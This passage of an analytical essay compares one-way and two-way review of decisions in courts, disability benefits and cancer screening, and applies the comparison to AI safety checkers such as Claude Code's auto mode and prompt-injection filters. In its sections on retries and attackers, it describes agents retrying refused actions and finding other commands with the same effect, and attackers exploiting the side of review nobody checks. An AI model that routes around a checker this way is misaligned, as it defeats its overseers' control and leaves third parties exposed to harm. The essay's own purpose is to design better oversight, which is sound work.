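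*Pro-Prosecution Doctrinal Drift in Criminal Sentencing* (Truesdale, 2017) describes the opposite drift, towards the prosecution, in federal sentencing. Both sides can appeal a sentence, but 99% of appeals come from the defence. The higher court usually upholds the sentence, partly because it defers to the trial judge, and each such decision adds a precedent that prosecutors can cite. Trial judges rarely write opinions on sentencing, so rulings that favour the defence tend to leave nothing similar for defendants to cite. Prosecutors can also choose not to appeal a lenient sentence, in case a higher court approves the reasoning behind it and makes it binding.

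Whether appeal decisions mostly favour the prosecution or the defence depends partly on how often appeals succeed. If a court hears only defence appeals and rejects nine out of ten, nine out of ten of its decisions favour the prosecution.

These decisions don't all have the same effect, however. When a higher court upholds a sentence out of deference, it says that the judge was allowed to choose it, so a different judge may still be free to choose a lighter one. One reversal can change a rule that nine decisions upholding sentences might leave unchanged. Truesdale argues that the nine still matter because prosecutors can fill their written arguments with favourable examples and defence lawyers can't. The 99% figure shows that the appeals are lopsided, but it doesn't measure how much sentences have changed as a result.

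King and Heise found a more even balance in state supreme courts, which produce much of the binding law. Prosecutors had brought 41% of the criminal appeals that these courts chose to hear and decided on the merits. Any drift that depends on higher courts hearing only from the defence should therefore be weaker there. Some scholars even think the government has the advantage, because it can coordinate its appeals across many cases and pick the ones most likely to produce a helpful precedent, while a defence lawyer has to put the current client first.

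For about a century, Colorado prosecutors have been able to appeal an acquittal, though the defendant stays free whatever the result (The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, 2025). The higher court declares the judgment "approved" or "disapproved", and its reasoning can guide later trials. A judge who leans toward the defence to avoid criticism therefore has somewhat less protection in Colorado than in other states. Comparing Colorado's rulings with those in similar states could help test Stith's argument, though the states would still differ in many other ways.

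### Countries that changed the direction

Italy might seem to offer a better test, because it has repeatedly changed who can appeal. Its appeal courts can re-examine the facts as well as the law, and until 2006 prosecutors and defendants had broadly equal rights to appeal.

In February 2006 the Italian parliament barred prosecutors from appealing acquittals unless decisive new evidence had emerged. They could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, the highest ordinary court, on questions of law. According to Macchia's history of Italian prosecutors' appeals, *Le impugnazioni del pubblico ministero* (2026), the president had sent an earlier version back to parliament because of constitutional concerns. Parliament added the exception for new evidence as a partial response.

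Supporters argued that if one judge has acquitted, there must be a reasonable doubt, so no second judge could properly convict. The Constitutional Court rejected this, reasoning that a second hearing is meant to check whether the first judge assessed the evidence correctly, and one can't begin by assuming that he or she did. The supporters' argument is also weaker than it seems, because a judge may acquit after plainly misreading the evidence, which isn't the same as having a reasonable doubt.

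The Italian Constitutional Court's *Judgment No. 26 of 2007* struck down the ban. The court accepted that prosecutors and defendants could have different rights, but required an adequate reason for any difference. The ban applied to every offence, and defendants gave up nothing in return. Later that year, the court also restored prosecutors' appeals in abbreviated trials, a faster procedure based largely on the investigation file.

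The court has accepted narrower limits. In 2008 it upheld a ban on appealing acquittals for minor offences tried by justices of the peace, and it later accepted some of the limits that a 2018 reform placed on prosecutors' appeals. In August 2024 parliament tried again with a larger group of offences, broadly those that prosecutors can send straight to trial before a single judge. The government said these crimes were less serious and easier to prove.

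Macchia doubts that the new limit is constitutional and points out some odd results. The prosecutor may be able to appeal if the judge convicts but rejects part of the charge, but not if the judge acquits altogether. The prosecutor also can't appeal an acquittal after a full trial, but can appeal a decision to end the same case at a preliminary hearing.

On April 8, 2026, the Milan Court of Appeal asked the Constitutional Court to decide whether the limit is valid. In *Appello negato al PM, problemi annunciati*, a commentary on the decision, Gialuz (2026) notes that in 2024 he had predicted such a challenge. When Macchia wrote in September 2026, the Constitutional Court had not yet set a hearing date.

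Another Italian case, the Constitutional Court's *Ordinanza 95/2026* (2026), concerns a defendant whom a military court acquitted because the offence was too trivial to punish. The defendant wanted to appeal because such a ruling implies guilt and can count against a person in a claim for damages or a disciplinary hearing, but the law barred the appeal. A system that sorts decisions into blocks and allows can overlook an "allow" that still harms the person who receives it.

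France had one-way appeals for little more than a year before it made them two-way. Until 2001 nobody could appeal the verdict of a cour d'assises, where jurors help try the most serious crimes. Lawmakers introduced appeals to correct the court's possible mistakes, as Chopard and colleagues note. At first only convicted defendants could appeal, but in 2002 prosecutors gained the right to appeal acquittals. An appeal is a complete new trial before another jury, whose verdict replaces the first, so the risk of a mistake in an appealed case is the second jury's risk of making one.

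We can't learn much about errors from either country. Italy's general ban lasted only about a year, and France's one-way period was almost as short. Even a clear change in the number of acquittals would be hard to interpret. A rise could mean that judges had become more careful about convicting, or that prosecutors had brought weaker cases, and we still wouldn't know how many of the acquitted people were guilty.

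In England and Wales, prosecutors can't appeal a jury's acquittal, as Djukic explains in a comparison of appeal systems, but lenient sentences can be challenged. Under the Criminal Justice Act 1988, the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, can ask the Court of Appeal to review a sentence for certain serious crimes as "unduly lenient". Any member of the public can ask the Attorney General to do this, so a review doesn't depend on the prosecutor in the case.

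This is close to flag-only review. Defendants have a separate clear-only route, which lets them appeal a sentence as too harsh without risking a heavier one overall. An English judge's sentence for one of these crimes can therefore be reversed as too lenient or too harsh. For a judge who dislikes being reversed, the safest choice is probably a sentence near the middle of the usual range. That may make sentences more consistent, but it could also discourage judges from departing from the range when an unusual case calls for it.

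### Whether an automatic checker would react

Some of these effects occur only when a person minds being reversed. An AI checker with a fixed model and fixed instructions won't become more lenient because another reviewer overrules it. It also won't check less carefully because someone else can correct its mistakes, unless its instructions mention the second review and the model responds to that.

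Retraining could produce a similar bias without any fear of reversal. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, a clear-only reviewer lifts about 941 wrong blocks and 18 correct ones. If developers train the first checker on those 959 reversals, every example teaches it to allow more. Adding the 121 blocks that the reviewer upheld would provide some balance. But the 10 harmful cases that the checker allowed would still be missing, because the reviewer never saw them. A random sample of allowed cases would help fill that gap.

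The people who run a checker can also react to reversals. If a company judges its staff by how often appeals succeed, those staff have much the same reason as a trial judge to avoid blocks that an appeal might overturn. Meta, by contrast, wanted a high overturn rate for cross-check. A developer who cares mainly about the final result may make the first stage stricter, as Anthropic did in auto mode, much like the judge who leans toward conviction because a higher court will review the case.

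Khanna's argument carries over least well to AI oversight. It depends on someone who gains from a block and can spend more to obtain it, and most AI safeguards have no equivalent of a prosecutor. It might apply to a content dispute in which a company or campaign group has only one chance to get a post removed.

One-way appeals can shift the law only where decisions set precedent, and a checker that judges each action afresh has none. An "always allow" rule in Claude Code works like a precedent because it settles later decisions, and developers can create a similar one by rewriting a checker's instructions after a successful appeal. If only blocked users can appeal, those revisions will tend to loosen the rules, much as Stith expected of the courts. If developers instead give the checker a file of past appeals to consult, and most of those appeals failed, the examples could push it toward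 blocking, as Truesdale describes in sentencing.

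## Checking both kinds of decision

A clear-only reviewer produces verdicts only on blocks. Developers can use these verdicts to count wrong blocks and train the first checker to make fewer, but not to learn how many harmful cases the checker allowed. Flag-only review finds missed harms but doesn't count wrong blocks.

If developers keep adjusting the checker in response to successful appeals, the uncounted error can grow while every recorded figure improves. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, 100 are harmful and the first checker starts with an FPR and an FNR of 10%. Suppose its developers relax it in three steps, and suspicion scores follow the same two bell curves as before:

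| FPR | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are right | Missed harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 990 | 8% | 10 |
| 5% | 495 | 14% | 18 |
| 2% | 198 | 26% | 31 |
| 1% | 99 | 37% | 41 |

The appeals would show wrong blocks falling by nine tenths. They would not show that missed harms had quadrupled.

### Learning from one-sided feedback

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long formalized this problem in *Apple Tasting* (2000). A learner sees apples one at a time and decides whether to taste each one. Tasting a bad apple and passing over a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. A learner that tastes only the apples it expects to be good may reject a good variety forever.

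One remedy is to taste some of the apples it would otherwise reject. Here is a simplified version of the arithmetic. Suppose a learner needs at most M corrections before it stops rejecting good apples, and it tastes each would-be reject with probability p. Each wrongly rejected apple then has only a chance p of producing a correction, so the learner passes over up to about M/p good apples before it has learned its lesson. Over T apples, it also tastes up to pT bad ones just to find out:

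Cost of learning = M/p + pT

This is smallest when p = √(M/T). If M is 10 and T is 100,000, the learner should taste 1% of the apples it would otherwise reject. It may then pass over 1,000 good apples and taste 1,000 bad ones, whereas with full feedback it would pass over at most 10 good ones.

Under clear-only review, blocking a case corresponds to tasting an apple, because only blocked cases reach the reviewer. But unlike the apple taster, an organisation can ask someone to examine an allowed case without blocking it. This takes reading time, but it provides the information without extra wrong blocks.

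Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) described a related difficulty, the selective labels problem. Their main example is bail. Only defendants whom a judge releases before trial can skip court or commit a crime, so nobody knows what the jailed ones would have done. If an algorithm recommends releasing someone the judge jailed, researchers can't check whether it was right. They could guess from similar defendants who went free, but the judge may have had a reason that isn't in the data, such as how the defendant behaved in the courtroom.

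Their solution, called contraction, uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and one judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants while another releases 800 of 1,000. The algorithm starts with the 900 defendants the lenient judge released and selects the 100 with the highest predicted risk to be jailed too. Researchers know what happened to the remaining 800, so they can compare their outcomes with those of the 800 the stricter judge released.

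Developers could do something similar by randomly splitting an AI checker's traffic between a strict version and a lenient one. This would measure how much harm the strict version's extra blocks prevent, but it would not cover cases that both versions block. The test also lets some harm happen, so it is suitable only when the harm is minor or easy to reverse.

### Auditing a random sample

A random audit measures the uncounted error directly. Under clear-only review, an auditor draws allowed cases at random and examines them carefully. If the share of allowed cases that are harmful is p, the chance that n draws are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if all n audited cases are harmless, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is about 3/n, or about 1% for 300 cases and 0.1% for 3,000.

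A small audit that finds nothing gives little reassurance when harm is rare. If the first checker in the example handled a million cases, it would allow 892,000, of which 1,000 would be harmful. An audit of 300 allowed cases would find no harmful ones about 71% of the time. The resulting upper bound of 1% on the harmful share of allowed cases would be compatible with almost 9,000 missed harms.

Auditing 10,000 cases is more informative. If 10 of them are harmful, the estimated rate is 0.1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. Across all 892,000 allowed cases, that rate implies about 890 missed harms, and plausibly between 450 and 1,600. If the checker also correctly blocked 9,000 harmful cases, its FNR is about 9% (range about 5% to 15%).

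The auditor must be much more accurate than an ordinary reviewer. An auditor who mistook one harmless case in 1,000 for a harmful one would report about 20 harmful cases in this sample instead of 10. Colleagues can re-examine those 20 with little effort, but that won't recover any harmful cases the auditor missed.

Auditors can read more of the suspicious cases without spoiling the estimate, provided they know each case's chance of selection. A harmful case that they had a probability π of drawing stands for 1/π cases:

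Estimated missed harms = the sum of 1/π over the harmful cases found

Suppose 20,000 of the allowed cases look somewhat suspicious. Auditors read 10% of them and find 40 harmful ones, each of which stands for 10. They read 1% of the other 872,000 and find 5, each of which stands for 100. The estimate for all allowed traffic is 400 + 500, or 900 harmful cases. Without these weights, finding 45 harmful cases among the 10,720 read would give an estimate of about 3,700.

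More than half of that estimate comes from five cases, so reading more of the ordinary-looking traffic would improve it most. The estimate also leaves out any case that had no chance of being selected. For instance, if OpenAI audited only the actions that reach Codex's reviewing agent, it would learn nothing about harm inside the sandbox.

### Misses that surface later

Some missed harms become apparent without an audit. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023) followed up 249,402 breast screenings in southern Denmark until the next screening or for up to 24 months. Doctors diagnosed 2,033 cancers, 558 (27.4%) of them between screenings.

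Not all 558 were mistakes, because some of the tumours were probably too small to see at the time or hadn't formed yet. But when the researchers ran AI software on the old scans, it flagged 126 of them, compared with 39 flagged by the first human readers. At that setting the software flagged only 3% of all scans, so chance alone would have caught far fewer. It also flagged a larger share of the cancers that surfaced within a year (28.6%) than of the later ones (19.8%), which fits with more of the early ones having already been visible. Even so, a flag from the software doesn't prove that a radiologist could have seen the tumour.

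*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) reports 5,977 cancers that Norwegian screening detected and 1,812 that surfaced between screenings. If all 1,812 were misses, the programme caught 76.7% of cancers. The true share is higher if some of those tumours formed after the scan, and lower if other missed tumours took more than two years to surface.

This works for breast cancer because most dangerous tumours eventually cause symptoms, and national registries link the diagnosis to the earlier scan. People will also notice if an AI agent deletes a database, but they may never trace a stolen password to the session that leaked it. Later outcomes are less useful for finding wrong blocks, since an action that never ran has no outcome. Screening clinics avoid this problem because the tests that follow a recall show whether the woman has cancer.

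### Deciding every case again

A second reviewer who decides every case afresh checks both kinds of decision. The US Social Security Administration, which pays benefits to people too disabled to work, once came close to this. State agencies make the first decision on a claim, and a claimant they refuse can appeal to one of the administration's own judges. Until the mid-1970s, its Appeals Council reviewed all the judges' decisions, according to *Social Security's Bellmon Reviews* (1989), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. In this system, a refusal corresponds to a block, and paying someone who doesn't qualify corresponds to a missed harm.

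*The Bellmon Report*, by the Social Security Administration, describes a later experiment with 3,600 of the judges' cases. Two groups of reviewers decided each case again without seeing the judge's decision. The judges had awarded benefits in 64% of the cases. The Appeals Council, using the same standards, would have awarded them in 48%, and an office using the state agencies' standards in 13%.

The Council refused 37% of the claims that the judges had allowed and allowed 21% of those they had refused. It therefore disagreed with about 24 awards and 8 refusals in every 100 cases. A review of awards alone would have found only the 24 disagreements that suggested the judges should be stricter.

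With so much disagreement, it's hard to say which verdicts were mistakes. The reviewers worked only from the files and hadn't met the claimants, as the judges had. When other judges decided some of the cases from files without information from the claimant's in-person appearance, the award rate fell from more than 60% to 46%, and to 31% when the files also lacked all the evidence added since the state agency's decision. A reviewer who sees less than the first decision-maker can replace good decisions with worse ones, however many cases they read.

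### Social Security's two opposite checks

The Social Security Administration now relies mainly on two one-way layers that point in opposite directions. Claimants can appeal against refusals, ultimately to a federal court. Separately, the law requires the administration to check at least half of the state agencies' awards before it pays them. The Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* gives these figures for the 2024 fiscal year:

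| Step | Awards |
|---|---|
| Subject to the check | 691,173 |
| Checked | 354,496 |
| Returned to the state agency | 14,616 |
| Changed to a refusal (projected) | 5,707 |
| Still refused after all appeals (estimated) | 3,143 |

The check changes 1.6% of the awards it covers, and the administration expects appeals to restore about 45% of the changed awards. Claimants' appeals therefore act as a clear-only layer behind the flag-only check.

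The 1.6% comes from a sample of the awards most likely to be wrong, so it isn't the error rate of all awards. A predictive model identifies those awards, according to the Social Security Administration's *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2026). The administration measures the states' overall accuracy with a different review, which takes equal numbers of awards and refusals. In the 2006 fiscal year, that review covered 38,190 cases, about 1.5% of initial claims (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2008).

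If a sample contains equal numbers of awards and refusals, the results must be weighted to estimate the overall error rate. Suppose states refuse two thirds of claims, and 2% of awards and 5% of refusals are wrong. Errors would make up 3.5% of the sample but 4% of all decisions.

The result also depends on what counts as an error. GAO's *Social Security Disability* notes that many people doubted a reported accuracy rate of 94%, because the review counted a judgement about eligibility as an error only if it was clearly wrong. The judges and the Appeals Council disagreed on nearly a third of cases, so a broader definition of error could give a very different figure.

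The Social Security Administration also checks some refusals, again using a model to find the doubtful ones, but the law doesn't require this. State agencies must correct the errors it finds, though those errors don't lower the agencies' official accuracy scores. Its *Annual Data for Disability Denial Reviews* covers these checks from 2013 onward. The checks matter most for people who were wrongly refused and never appealed, since nothing else is likely to help them.

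### The dispute over generous judges

In the 1980s the administration got into trouble over whose awards it checked. Congress worried that judges were overturning too many refusals, so in 1980 it passed an amendment by Senator Henry Bellmon ordering reviews of their decisions. The administration began with 106 judges, about 13% of the total, who awarded benefits in at least 70% of their cases. It planned to check all of their awards and none of their refusals.

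Its reasons were defensible. Claimants already appealed many refusals, while nobody appealed awards. In the experiment with 3,600 cases, generous judges' awards had also been wrong more often, if we take the Appeals Council's verdict as correct.

The judges' association sued, arguing that the programme pressed its members to refuse more claims. One judge testified that he felt compelled to practise "defensive adjudication", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Ass'n of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984). The official in charge had a performance plan that included reducing award rates, though he said the real goal was accuracy. A claimant and the City of New York also challenged the policy in *Stieberger v. Heckler* (1985), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York.

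The District of Columbia court found no evidence that any judge had consciously given in to the pressure, but thought it might have influenced some close cases. The court thought that reviewing random samples of both awards and unappealed refusals would be a fairer way to improve accuracy. It still ruled for the administration, which had by then stopped targeting individual judges.

GAO reports that award rates fell from 61.8% in 1981 to 54.5% in 1983, then rose to 61.5% by 1986, after the targeting had ended. This pattern fits the judges' complaint, but disability law changed during the same years, and GAO could not say whether the reviews had caused the fall.

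The Appeals Council's rate of intervention for the targeted judges also moved closer to the rate for judges in general, which encouraged the administration. Better judging could explain this, but so could judges refusing doubtful claims to be safe, since the programme largely ignored refusals. Chance may also have contributed, because judges picked for an unusually bad record tend to look more ordinary later.

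GAO also traced what happened to 5,860 awards from the random sample that replaced the targeting:

| Appeals Council's decision in 1985 | Awards | Claimants who later received benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 5,331 | All |
| Sent back to a judge | 298 | 278 |
| Reversed | 231 | 156 |

The Council objected to 9% of the awards, but only 92 claimants (1.6%) ended up without benefits, with three cases still undecided. Claimants took 136 of the reversals to federal court, and the courts upheld 12. The Council may have been right in some of the others. The courts sent 64 back for another decision, and the administration openly declined to follow some court rulings on disability law, so the two sides were partly applying different rules.

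Concern about generous judges persisted. In a later audit, the SSA Office of the Inspector General examined 275 awards by 44 judges with unusual records and estimated that a check before payment would have stopped 38 of them. Over seven years, that implied about 24,900 improper awards, worth about $2 billion. The estimate covers only improper awards, so it doesn't show how many people other judges wrongly refused.

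The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) looks for explanations at both ends of the range. That is a better starting point, because the rates alone can't show which judges are mistaken. If two judges receive a similar mix of cases and one awards benefits in 90% of them and the other in 50%, at least one must be wrong fairly often, but it could be either.

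### Double reading with arbitration

In the Danish screening programme, two radiologists read every scan without seeing each other's verdict. A third, who can see both verdicts, settles disagreements. Kühl and colleagues measured how each stage performed:

| Reading | Cancers caught | Healthy women flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 63.5% | 2.3% |
| Second reader | 67.8% | 2.0% |
| Combined, with arbitration | 74.0% | 2.2% |

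The combined reading caught more cancer than either reader alone and flagged slightly fewer healthy women than the first reader. It caught about 213 more cancers than the first reader but required about 257,000 extra readings, or roughly 1,200 for each additional cancer. Part of the gain came from the second readers' greater experience. Radiologists with at least ten years' experience did 68% of the second readings but only 12% of the first.

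Only 3% of screenings went to arbitration. The arbitrators flagged 91.2% of the cancers they saw and wrongly dismissed the rest. More cancers were missed because both readers passed over them, so they never reached arbitration. The published rates imply that this happened to roughly 24% of all cancers, twice what independent errors would produce. Many of those tumours were probably not yet visible to anyone, which would make the readers' errors look more alike than they were.

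Norway's screening programme sends a case to a consensus meeting if either reader is at all suspicious. Hovda and colleagues found that these meetings considered 89,297 examinations and recalled 32,840 women, dismissing 63% of the suspicions. Some of the women who were not recalled were later found to have cancer. Among the later-surfacing cancers whose scans AI software ranked in the most suspicious 3%, 60 had received a "probably benign" score from one radiologist and a negative score from the other. The programme had not recalled 52 of those women.

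Software could also help with cases that both readers call normal. If Norway's meetings had also reviewed the 1% of scans that software rated most suspicious, they would have discussed about 4,000 more cases, including those of 96 women whose cancers were found between screenings. The meetings might have dismissed some of these cases, just as the German meetings dismissed half of the alerts that radiologists accepted.

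### Accepting "harmless" only when two systems agree

Reading everything twice is easier when both readers are software. In *HydroJEV*, Mu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a cascade on simulated alarms from water-supply networks. An alarm could mean a cyberattack, a physical fault such as a burst pipe, an unusual but legitimate change in operation, or a broken sensor. The researchers treated the last two as harmless.

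A fast AI model called Jev classifies each alarm in about a second, and a hand-written set of rules classifies it separately. If both give the same harmless explanation, the system accepts it. Every other alarm goes to a slower language model, which can classify it as harmless or dangerous. Unlike Danish double reading, this design re-examines alarms that Jev and the rules both classify as dangerous.

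Across eight test sets, requiring agreement reduced the share of alarms that the cascade accepted without further review from 45% to 29%. The share of acceptances that were correct rose from 75% to 83%. On two fresh sets of 200 alarms, the cascade reduced the language model's work by 35% and 38%, and its overall accuracy was about the same as if the language model had judged every alarm.

That average doesn't show a loss on one of the fresh sets, which contained new kinds of events that resembled one another, such as attacks that looked like a routine switch between pumps. The cascade accepted 76 of those alarms as harmless, although 21 were attacks and 10 were pump failures. The main reviewing model gave 20 of the 50 attacks some kind of suspicious verdict on its own, but only 15 with the cascade in front of it. Overall accuracy didn't suffer because the model usually named the wrong cause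 for these attacks anyway. But even a wrong verdict of "physical fault" will probably lead an operator to investigate, whereas "normal operation" won't.

Half the alarms in each set were attacks or physical faults, so the cascade's acceptances would be right more often in a network where such events are rare. But nobody checks the alarms that both systems classify as harmless, which leaves the same gap as clear-only review. A random audit would help close this gap. In the set of look-alike events, re-examining ten of the 76 acceptances would almost certainly have exposed the problem.

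### Cost, delay and finality

Checking both kinds of decision costs more than checking one, although checking only a sample reduces the cost. The Social Security Administration estimates the cost of its 2024 checks at $74 million, including later appeals, and the lifetime savings at $919 million, or about $12 for every $1 spent. For the 1985 sample, GAO estimated costs of $2.4 million and savings of $6.2 million, or about $2.60 for every $1. The newer checks save more per dollar because each check costs less and each refusal saves more, not because they find more mistakes.

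Judging such a programme by its savings is one-sided, because correcting a wrongful refusal costs the government money. A check of refusals would look wasteful by this measure even if it worked perfectly.

Reviewing awards delays payments to people who have done nothing wrong. Most claimants in the 1985 sample waited about a month longer for their first payment, but those whose awards the Appeals Council reversed or sent back waited roughly 10 to 43 months. In 1988 Congress required interim payments when the Council took more than 110 days to review an award, and let claimants keep the money even if they lost. An AI checker could similarly let reversible actions proceed during a second review and hold only irreversible ones.

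Two-way review also makes favourable decisions harder to rely on, which is one of the main arguments against letting prosecutors appeal acquittals. An organisation can avoid some of this problem by measuring mistakes without reversing them. The experiment with 3,600 Social Security cases changed none of the original decisions, and when Colorado prosecutors appeal an acquittal, the defendant stays free. Such checks can improve later decisions, but they leave known mistakes in place. A deadline for reopening cases is a compromise that allows some corrections and lets people stop worrying once it passes.

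### Trying again until something works

Without finality, a person who loses can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the risk that at least one wrongly succeeds grows as it does in a chain of clear-only reviews. If each attempt has a 10% chance of wrongly succeeding, the risk is 27% after three attempts and 65% after ten. Repeated prosecution carries the same risk. If each trial has a 5% chance of convicting an innocent person, a prosecutor who could hold five trials would have about a 23% chance of a conviction.

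Trying again can be legitimate. In GAO's study, 96 claimants did not go to court after the Appeals Council reversed their awards, and 41 of them later won benefits with a new application. Some may have become sicker or found better evidence, while others may have reached a more generous decision-maker.

After a refusal, an AI agent can try again within seconds. Claude Code's auto mode misses 17% of overeager actions, and an agent gets three attempts before control returns to the user. If those attempts were independent, the agent would have a 43% chance of getting something harmful past the checker. They aren't independent, because a checker that has refused a command will usually refuse an identical one. The greater risk is that the agent finds a different command with the same effect.

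One defence is to show the reviewer the earlier refusals and require new evidence for a different verdict. This makes repeated attempts less rewarding, but it also loses some of the benefit of a fresh review, since reviewers that can see an earlier verdict tend to repeat it.

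## Deciding which error to leave uncorrected

Few organisations have the resources to check every decision for both kinds of error, so most have to choose which kind to leave uncorrected. They can make part of that choice by calculation.

### The break-even ratio

A clear-only layer is worth having if the wrong blocks it removes cost more than the missed harms it adds. Let d be the base rate, W the cost of a wrong block and M the cost of a missed harm. If the layer lowers the FPR by A and raises the FNR by B, it pays when:

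(1 − d) × A × W > d × B × M

Rearranging this gives a limit on how much worse a missed harm can be than a wrong block:

M/W < [(1 − d)/d] × (A/B)

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. In Claude Code's auto mode, the second look lowers the FPR by 8.1 percentage points and raises the FNR for overeager actions by 10.4, so A/B is about 0.78. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second look is worthwhile as long as a missed harm is less than about 780 times as bad as a wrong block. If one in 100 is dangerous, the limit is about 77 times.

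If each retry after a wrong block wastes ten seconds, 780 retries waste a little over two hours and 77 waste about 13 minutes. Someone whose agent works on a disposable copy of a project would probably accept either figure, but someone whose agent can reach the company's customer database might accept neither.

The prompt-injection filter CASCADE gives a very different answer. Releasing the 90 texts that its review model judged harmless would have removed 57 wrong blocks and added 33 missed harms, which pays only if a missed harm costs less than about 1.7 wrong blocks. Letting an attack through is surely worse than that, so on its own test set CASCADE was right to hold the texts. But about 70% of that test set was malicious. The table shows both break-even ratios at other base rates, if the measured error rates stay the same:

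| Base rate | Auto mode's second look | Releasing CASCADE's "harmless" texts |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 7 | 36 |
| 1% | 77 | 390 |
| 0.1% | 780 | 3,900 |
| 0.01% | 7,800 | 39,500 |

For a flag-only layer, A is the rise in the FPR, B is the fall in the FNR, and the inequality reverses. The layer is worth running if a missed harm is worse than a false alarm by more than the break-even ratio. At a realistic base rate, the language model in Cisco's skill scanner is worth running if installing a malicious skill is more than about 22 times as bad as losing a harmless one. That seems likely when the malicious skill can steal passwords.

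### When nobody knows the base rate

When harm is rare, a tenfold mistake about the base rate changes the break-even ratio about tenfold. Developers often don't know the base rate to within a factor of ten, and counting a checker's alarms doesn't improve their estimate much.

Suppose auto mode's first look flags 8.6% of a company's actions. It flags 8.5% of harmless ones, so the small excess suggests that about 0.12% of all actions are dangerous, which gives a break-even ratio of about 660. But the 8.5% comes from a sample of 10,000 actions and has a margin of error of about half a percentage point. If the true figure were 8.0%, the same flag rate would imply that 0.7% of actions are dangerous, and the ratio would be about 110. If it were 8.6%, the flag rate would imply no dangerous actions, and the second look would be worth using however harmful a missed dangerous action would be.

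The checker's own error rates are also uncertain. The test included so few overeager actions that the true rise in the FNR could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 22 points. At a base rate of one in 1,000, that puts the ratio between about 370 and 2,000. Anthropic also tuned the first look on the same small set of overeager actions, so its low miss rate may not hold on new ones.

A rough range can still be enough to decide. If a developer is confident that fewer than one action in 1,000 is dangerous and that a typical missed harm does less damage than 100 wrong blocks, no value in the range above changes the decision. If plausible estimates of the damage fall inside the range, a random audit of allowed actions would probably help more than further argument about W and M.

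### Why one average cost can mislead

M is an average, and a few disasters can account for most of it. Suppose 99 of every 100 missed harms are each as bad as five wrong blocks, and the hundredth destroys a production database, which is as bad as 100,000 wrong blocks. The average is then about 1,005 wrong blocks, which is above auto mode's limit of 780, but without the database it is five. A developer who applied one rule to everything would either give up a useful second look or accept the risk to the database. It would be better to let the second look lift most blocks but send any command that touches the database to a person. Anthropic similarly warns against replacing careful human review with auto mode on "high-stakes infrastructure".

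The harm from a wrong block also depends on how many came before it in the session. The first makes the agent retry, but the twentieth stops the agent and calls the user back. Frequent interruptions may lead users to switch the checker off.

This last possibility can reverse the calculation. Suppose the extra blocks from running the first look alone led a share s of users to turn off all checks, and those users' agents attempted as many dangerous actions as everyone else's. Since the first look misses 6.6% of overeager actions, the overall FNR would be:

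6.6% + s × 93.4%

That exceeds the 17% for both looks together once s is above about 11%. A layer that can only lift blocks therefore reduces missed harm if more than about one user in nine would otherwise stop using the checker. Nobody has published an estimate of s, but a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already started with permission checks off in June 2026.

### Whether each error can be undone

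A mistake that someone can easily reverse deserves less weight than a permanent one. This is why auto mode leaves edits to project files unchecked, since the user can restore the old version. But Anthropic did design auto mode to stop actions like one agent's attempt to share a script for debugging by posting it to an outside website. Deleting the post afterwards wouldn't undo the leak if someone had already read it.

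In such cases, a blocked action can usually run later, but a leak can't be undone. The averages don't show this advantage of blocking, which favours sending doubtful irreversible actions to a person, even if most turn out to be harmless.

But some blocks are also irreversible. A patient whose insurer wrongly refuses urgent treatment may get sicker before the appeal succeeds, and a post about tomorrow's election is useless if a platform restores it next week. In these cases both errors are permanent, and a slow clear-only review mostly corrects the record without undoing the harm. Meta's cross-check had the opposite problem, because harmful posts stayed up during review.

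The ability to retry matters for similar reasons. When auto mode refuses an agent's action, the agent can often find a safer way within seconds. A job applicant rejected by screening software can't do this. They could apply elsewhere, but if other employers use the same software, it may wrongly reject them each time.

### Who bears the error

The formula adds up losses as if they all fell on one person. Often they fall on different people, and the person choosing the direction of appeal bears only one of them.

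If an agent skips a safety check to finish a software release, its user saves a few minutes and everyone who relies on the shared system bears the risk. If that user set W and M, they would weigh their own delays more heavily than their colleagues' losses and would have more actions cleared than is good for the group. Anthropic partly guards against this with more than twenty default rules about what to block. One group of rules covers actions that affect others, such as changing shared resources or deleting jobs the agent didn't create. Others cover permanent loss, weakened security and the use of untrusted code or credentials. But users can change these rules, so the people the rules constrain can also weaken the protection for third parties.

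A health insurer has the reverse incentive. It pays for treatment it approves by mistake, while the patient bears most of the harm from a mistaken denial. Financially, the insurer would therefore prefer a second reviewer who looks for unnecessary approvals. An outsider who considered both the insurer's losses and the harm to patients might want the second reviewer to check denials instead.

Adding up the harm from errors also ignores how it is distributed. If a filter wrongly blocks 1,000 people once each, the total may be the same as if it wrongly blocks one person 1,000 times, but that one person could lose their livelihood. An organisation that reports only its false positive rate would not notice the difference.

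### Attackers who use the unguarded side

The formula treats the base rate as fixed, but people who want to cause harm respond to their odds of success. In Anthropic's test of artificial data leaks, 1.8% got past the first look alone, and 5.7% got through once the second look was added. Suppose a successful leak is worth $1,000 to an attacker and each attempt costs $40. With only the first look, an attempt is worth $18 on average, so attackers have no financial reason to try. With both looks, it is worth $57, so attackers who know this do have a reason. The second look can therefore increase the number of attempts as well as letting through an extra 3.9% of them.

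This example assumes attackers know the odds better than they really would. And if success were worth $10,000, a second look might not change their behavior, since attempts would be profitable with or without it. But the example still shows why the break-even ratio is more reliable for an agent's honest mistakes than for deliberate attacks.

Attackers can exploit flag-only review too. If a platform can add blocks on request but offers no way to lift them, a business can file false reports against a rival, knowing that any wrongful block will stand. Whoever chooses the direction of review therefore needs to ask who would gain from each kind of error and how easily they could cause it.

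### The case for protecting the accused

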